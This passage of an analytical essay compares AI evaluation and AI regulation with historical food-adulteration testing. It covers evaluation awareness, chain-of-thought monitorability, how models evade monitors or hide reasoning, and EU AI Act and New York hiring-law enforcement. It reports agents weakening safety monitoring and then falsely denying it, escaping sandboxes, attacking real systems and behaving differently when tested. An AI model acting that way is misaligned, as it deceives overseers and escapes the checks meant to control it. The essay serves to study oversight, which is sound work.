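The exercise is good evidence that access matters, though it involved only one planted goal. It is weaker evidence of how often an audit of an ordinary model would be right, because the teams knew there was something to find, whereas most models an inspector examined might have no hidden goal. A fuller trial would include several models without a planted goal and count how many the auditors wrongly reported as having one. A goal that arises by accident during training may also be harder to find than one that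 researchers planted using thousands of documents.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one random example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats.

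Recognising a test can change what a model does, as Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited its reasoning to strengthen that idea, and more common when they removed it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

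A simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The evaluators would measure

2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

Running the same tests 10,000 times would make the 0.2% more precise without bringing it any closer to 2%.

Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest research. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that models never consider this. But a model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results are worthless.

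A test can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another AI model simulated the whole scenario. Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A model that realised the scenario was simulated might take more such actions than it would in use, although agents from several companies had by then attacked real systems during tests.

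More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its own evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The changes were sensible, but agents may find it easier to recognise a more restricted environment as a test.

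### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model plans to break a rule, the plan may appear there before the model acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from competing laboratories, universities and AISI described this as an opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

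The early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. The conference version of the study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three kinds of test:

- An intervention test changes something that should affect the model's behaviour, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect.
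- A process test checks whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.
- An outcome-property test checks whether a reader of the reasoning can tell if the result has some feature, such as a security flaw.

Most leading models did well, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to, which suggested they would struggle to mislead a monitor.

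Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked several properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable. By December 2026, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A test that relies on a model's written reasoning may miss reasoning the model does not write down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measured what models can do when instructed and did not establish how often they do it unprompted.

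In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 evaded the monitor at least three times as often as earlier models did. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The comparison also leaves out runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in almost two-thirds of its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

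OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, helps explain the trend. The study used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining reasoned better without writing, and some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on other models' output could increase control over the text. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

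This is a serious problem because developers are trying to improve prediction. New chemistry helped food analysts as well as adulterators, but better pretraining does not automatically improve the overseers' tools. A better model may, however, also make a better monitor.

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also damage the evidence. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

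This probably happens because a model can avoid this kind of penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and training reinforces both responses. An overseer who counted only open mentions would have reported a great success, much as official milk figures improved while dealers thinned milk to the legal limit. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator that fined developers for every suspicious sentence in that reasoning would push them to penalise it.

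Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewarded a model for writing reasoning that was informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which is one way a model can learn to fool the monitor. Still, reasoning can predict an answer well while omitting the motive behind it, and nobody knows whether the method would keep working on much larger models.

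Regulators could at least ask developers to measure monitorability. When safety researchers said that Astra reasoned less in visible text, Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report on monitorability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how unwritten reasoning changes as pretraining improves. A duty to publish these results would be easy to enforce, but a minimum standard would be harder to write because nobody has worked out how much monitorability is enough.

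### What developers catch in use

Watching agents at work avoids some of the problems of an artificial test. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to contact. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

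In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post from the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) concludes that current models are still rather bad at concealing what they have done. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But Rein advises investigators to treat an agent's own records as untrusted, and developers to protect the systems that store them as carefully as other critical security systems.

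On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless persistence with a task but that it had no satisfying explanation. A record can show what an agent did without showing why, just as an analyst could find too little fat in milk without knowing who had removed it.

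Published incidents also include only those that somebody noticed, so nineteen cases might be nearly all that occurred or a small fraction. Developers can estimate how much their monitors miss by having a separate team stage misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors flag. Food laboratories do something similar when they add a known amount of a toxin to clean material. The developers' estimate will be too low if real misbehaviour is subtler than the staged kind.

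Disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Information Age*. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating afterwards. Late disclosure mainly hinders investigation, because outsiders may no longer be able to examine the same model or records.

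### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

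METR did not accept that Anthropic had shown its models to be free of dangerous aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

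The judgement is therefore likely to go out of date as models become more capable. It also depends on knowing what the models can do, so a model that concealed its abilities could undermine the strongest part of the case. An auditor who had read only the public report would probably have rated Anthropic's monitoring more highly, which is a good reason to give outside reviewers confidential access. METR's review is still an expert opinion, and a regulator could not base a pass mark on a "best guess".

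### Volkswagen and the measurement trap

A milk seller may react to being tested, but the milk itself does not. The makers of Mystin and the dealers who put melamine in milk had to find out what a test measured and then design a way past it. Even the farmers who supplied the City of London with milk had to suspect that officials were watching before they could behave better.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in summer 2026, argues that a model can learn to do well under test conditions without anybody deciding that it should behave differently elsewhere. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people know how they are measured, they work on the measure instead of what it is supposed to track. Developers compete on benchmarks, so training favours whatever raises the scores.

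Gasser and colleagues use Volkswagen as an example of people deliberately cheating a test. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of the deliberate cheating in 2015. Gasser and colleagues think an AI developer could do the same on purpose, but they consider it a deeper risk that a model could start doing it through training alone.

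Gasser and colleagues make a strong argument about incentives, but they overstate how quickly models change when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is still going on. Most models' parameters stay fixed during a test. A model can recognise a test from the text in front of it, but a lasting change usually comes later, when a developer trains it again. Evaluators therefore have some control, because they can keep their questions and the answers they are looking for out of the next round of training.

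The Volkswagen case also shows how checks outside the laboratory can help correct a failing test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory, which revealed the cheating without anyone having to read the software first. Gasser and colleagues similarly want regulators to keep checking whether test scores still match what happens in use. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, and they want each test to expire unless somebody shows again that it works. They cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release much less developed than testing before it.

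### What evaluators can do that milk analysts could not

Defenders of AI testing can reply that a model is in some ways easier to study than a dairy cow, because nobody could repeat a milking with one detail changed. Evaluators can run identical copies of a model thousands of times and change only one sentence of the prompt. If the model behaves worse whenever that sentence suggests nobody is watching, the evaluators have direct evidence that it acts differently when watched.

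Repeating a test can also reveal rare behaviour. Evaluators need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. That many runs is feasible for short tasks. But the result covers only situations like the ones they tried, and the model might have identified all of those as tests.

Evaluators can also examine and alter a model's internals, whereas a food analyst had no way to remove a dairyman's suspicion that a customer was an inspector. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit included statements by the model that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

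Researchers have mostly shown that these techniques work on models in which they already knew what to look for. Regulators usually lack the access to models that the techniques require, and developers could spoil the techniques by training a model until the warning signs disappear, as Google accidentally did with written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. With these techniques, testing isn't hopeless, but evaluators are still much better at showing that a model has misbehaved than at showing that it won't.

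Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that we must not give up the ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable. The table shows how far these five behaviours fall short of the requirements for an enforceable rule.

| Requirement | Sandbagging | Hidden goals | Deception | Acting differently when watched | Omitted reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the offence | Clear, but intent is hard to prove | No agreed line between a goal and a habit | Clear for false statements, less so for omissions | Clear, though some differences are harmless | No agreed list of what a model must write down |
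| Test with known error rates | Misses and false positives seen in trials, no general rates | Some results for planted goals only | Good where records show the truth, unknown elsewhere | Measured for recognising tests, not for changed conduct in general | Partly measured, through imperfect stand-ins |
| Reference range | The same model after training that draws out its ability | Models without a planted goal, still too few | The agent's records | The same model in real use | The same model's answers when evaluators change the input |
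| Access to samples | Best tests need permission to train the model | Internals and training data | Complete, protected logs | Records of real use | Full reasoning, which companies may withhold |
| Arbiter | No official referee | No official referee | Courts can judge false statements, but have no technical referee | No official referee | No official referee |
| Test that works when sellers know it | Weak if the model imitates a less able one | Unknown | Partly, if the agent cannot alter the records | Weak if tests remain recognisable | Weak if training penalises what the model writes |

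## AI rules written ahead of their tests

Legislators have written AI rules before evaluators have solved these problems. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since February 2025. Several depend on things nobody can yet measure well enough to satisfy a court. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, Local Law 144, did come with a simple metric, but it has had little enforcement.

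| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: duty to evaluate the most capable models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: duty to mark synthetic content | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: ban on nudification | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
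| New York: Local Law 144 | January 2023, enforced from July 2023 | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones |

For large companies, the EU maximum is whichever amount is higher.

### Manipulation that causes harm

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. An authority would have to prove that

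1. the system used such a technique,
2. the technique was meant to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or had that effect,
3. it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and
4. the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Transcripts or the developer's hidden instructions may prove the first point. The third is harder to prove, because persuasion experiments measure only average effects. But the ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so an authority could run its own experiment. It might give each volunteer one of two shopping chatbots, identical except that one plays down the cost of cancelling. If more people bought from that one and fewer could state the terms afterwards, the authority would have good evidence on the second and third points.

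Harm is the hardest to test, because an experiment expected to do volunteers significant harm would be unethical. The evidence has to come from real victims, for whom there is no comparison group. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list factors to consider, such as how severe and how reversible the harm is, but set no threshold.

The ban therefore lacks both a precise definition and a test with known error rates. It has applied for 22 months, and no authority seems to have announced a fine under it. The closest food case is the 1906 American ban on added poisons that might injure health. Chemists could detect the poison, but juries had to decide whether it might injure health. So far the AI ban has led to more guidance than tests. Researchers were already measuring persuasion for other reasons.

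### Marking synthetic content

Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The standard also depends on cost and the state of the art, so a mark that complies today may fall short in two years, even if nobody amends the Act.

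An inspector can easily check whether a mark is present by generating an image and running the company's detector on it. Proving that the mark isn't good enough is much harder, because the inspector would need to know how often the detector misses marked images after ordinary handling, how often it flags human work, and whether the company could have afforded something better.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is meant to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted it with help from three Commission-funded studies on marking text, audio, and images and video. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique currently meets all four parts of the standard. Companies that sign the code therefore generally have to combine techniques, including digitally signed metadata that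 travels with the file and a watermark hidden in the content. They must also give users and researchers a way to check for the marks, usually free of charge. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that the code does not require forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, because they are not mature enough.

The code does not yet have a common test. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies must use their own benchmarks and industry practice until the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI models, approves recognised benchmarks. Suppose one company reports that its detector recognises 98% of its images after light compression, and another reports 85% after compression, cropping and a screenshot. The second watermark could easily be better, but nobody can tell from these figures. The Westminster milk chemists had the same problem when each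 chose a different standard of comparison.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signing changes what an authority has to prove, because enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and authorities in different countries will judge them case by case. The older systems did not have to comply until 2 December, so it is too early to expect fines.

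This rule has done the most to produce tests. Before it applied, only 38% of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Signatories to the code now have to supply detectors and measure how well they work, and PLMJ says that under the code, watermarks should work across companies by 2 February 2027. The techniques existed before the rule, so the Act deserves credit mainly for getting companies to use and test them. The nearest food case is the EU's rule that developers of genetically modified food must supply a detection method, though an official laboratory checks that method before the food goes on sale.

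Even a good test would not settle who is liable when somebody removes the mark from a deepfake and spreads it on social media. Slaughter and May raise this question for cases where the company that made the generator had used a robust mark. The code tells companies to forbid removal in their terms of use, but this will not deter anyone who intends to deceive people.

### Evaluations that reflect the state of the art

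Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act identifies partly by the computation used to train them. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar observe that this requires evaluation by law but leaves developers to work out what it involves.

The two halves of the phrase are also hard to satisfy together. Agreeing on a standard protocol takes time, and researchers may find a better one in the meantime. A new method of searching for hidden goals could be the best available for a year before anybody standardises it.

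The Commission can enforce this duty without proving that a model is dangerous. If a developer never ran an evaluation, the Commission can show that from the developer's records. If the developer did run one, the Commission has to show that it was not good enough, and for some risks there is no agreed standard for judging that.

A separate code of practice, for general-purpose models, lists four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control has no settled definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use, then looked for a definition to borrow from defence, aviation and nuclear safety, without success. A review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic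 General-Purpose AI*, found that evidence on the relevant abilities and tendencies was scattered and that researchers had evaluated it unevenly.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked whether popular benchmarks could supply what the code requires. They sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the code. Experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand. The researchers then tried three AI models on the same sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts to label the rest.

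| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
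| Carrying out AI research | 0 |

The last three abilities are central to losing control of a model. Prandi and colleagues did count 844 questions as relevant to loss of control in some way, but 813 of them concerned misalignment. Those mostly tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still disable its monitor.

Prandi and colleagues counted 88% of the questions as relevant to manipulation, but nearly all of those concern bias or making things up. Only 642 of the 171,846, or fewer than 4 in 1,000, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The count for making things up is also too high, because it includes ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer was treated as an invention.

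When labelling the sample, the AI model missed about a quarter of the abilities that the experts had identified, so it may have overlooked a few relevant questions. The total is also inflated because it includes 115,700 questions from a benchmark called MMLU, whose actual test has only about 14,000. The rest are mostly practice questions meant for training. Neither problem casts much doubt on the zero counts.

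The more important limit is the study's choice of benchmarks. Caban describes the result as zero coverage across all public benchmarks, but Prandi and colleagues chose six general ones and left out coding tests, some of which are relevant to whether a model could do AI research. Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have also built tests of deception, autonomy and evading oversight. The study shows that a developer could not comply by reporting its scores on the usual benchmarks, but it leaves open whether better tests exist.

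The duty therefore has no definition for one of its four main risks, and the error rates of most of the tests it relies on are unknown. The closest food case is the FDA's early demand for the best practical assay for animal drugs. That demand became harder to meet each time chemists improved their methods.

It is hard to tell whether Article 55 is producing tests. Developers now have a legal reason to evaluate their models for loss of control, and more of them do so. But the leading companies and government institutes had begun this work before the duty applied, and several companies had voluntarily promised to do it. The Act probably matters more for developers that would otherwise have run only the usual exams.

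### The first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, order them to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them. Its first targets will probably be OpenAI and Anthropic. In addition to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

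The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

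The companies disclosed the hacks, so no evaluation is needed to establish that they happened. The dispute is about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This view has some support in the code for general-purpose models, under which, as Prandi and colleagues describe it, developers should look for risks before and during development.

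That would punish a hack indirectly, but officials often have to charge what they can prove, as the FDA did when it seized Elixir Sulfanilamide over its name. A decision against either company would also give developers the first official example of an inadequate risk assessment, which may be more useful to them than another general guideline. The definition of the offence is the requirement still in doubt, in particular whether it covers a model not yet on sale.

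### A postponement and a new ban

The EU has already postponed some duties because the means of checking compliance were not ready. The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that important technical standards were still missing, so companies did not know how to show that they complied. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

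The Act did prompt standards bodies to start work, but they did not finish in time, and legislators postponed the deadline. This is a problem for the view that passing a rule will get its test developed. Companies and standards bodies may now expect another postponement, which weakens the next deadline. The EU could also be tempted to postpone its 2028 deadline for honey testing methods.

The same amendment added a ban on nudification, the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The EU's national governments and the European Parliament both added versions of it in March 2026, a few months after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. As with American food law, a scandal influenced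 the timing more than a new test did.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as well as child sexual abuse material. This ban is much easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation, because an investigator can see most of the offence in the output and ask the person depicted about consent, without having to measure a change in anyone's state of mind.

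The output alone is not always enough to convict the company, though. The case is simple if the company designed its system to make such images. The closest parallel in food law is the 1816 ban on keeping cocculus indicus, a poisonous berry, in a brewery, where it had no honest use. For a general image generator, the authority must also show that such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and that the company lacked adequate safeguards.

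An inspector can test safeguards by trying to get round them, but the law does not set an acceptable failure rate. If a generator produces a forbidden image once in 200 attempts, an inspector would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A popular service that received a million such requests would produce about 5,000 forbidden images. Somebody has to decide whether safeguards that fail at this rate "reliably prevent" the abuse. Testing for child abuse material is harder still, because a successful test would create material that is normally illegal to make.

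The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban had applied for only a few days by early December, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of fines. The ban needs new tests less than the other EU rules do, but it does need an agreed way to probe safeguards. The guidelines are the obvious place to set one out.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

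The city's rules specify the metric, called the impact ratio. An auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool selects 60 of the women (30%) and 100 of the men (50%). The ratio for women is

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

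The calculation is simple, but the result needs interpreting. If the tool had selected three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio would also be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. The ratio does not account for how well qualified the applicants were.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so it allows a New York employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. A rejected applicant could still sue under other laws and cite the audit.

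Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly. An employer whose managers give other factors at least as much weight as the software's score may not have to publish anything, and outsiders cannot tell it from one that is ignoring the law.

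In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters were misrouted. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors did not prove that all 17 were violations, but the gap suggests that the department was missing many.

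The closest parallel in food law is the 1860 Act, which left suspicious customers to find an analyst themselves. Job applicants are worse off, because a grocer's customer at least had the coffee to test, while an applicant may not know that software was used. Of the six requirements, the hiring law mainly lacks access to samples and a clear enough definition of the tools it covers.

The law created some work for bias auditors but has done little to improve their test. The metric came from the federal guidelines, and so few audits have been published that there is little to compare or dispute. The fines can be large. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used one tool illegally for a year could owe more than $500,000. But as long as the city hardly ever checks, an employer with a bad impact ratio may reasonably judge that publishing it carries a greater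 legal risk than staying silent.
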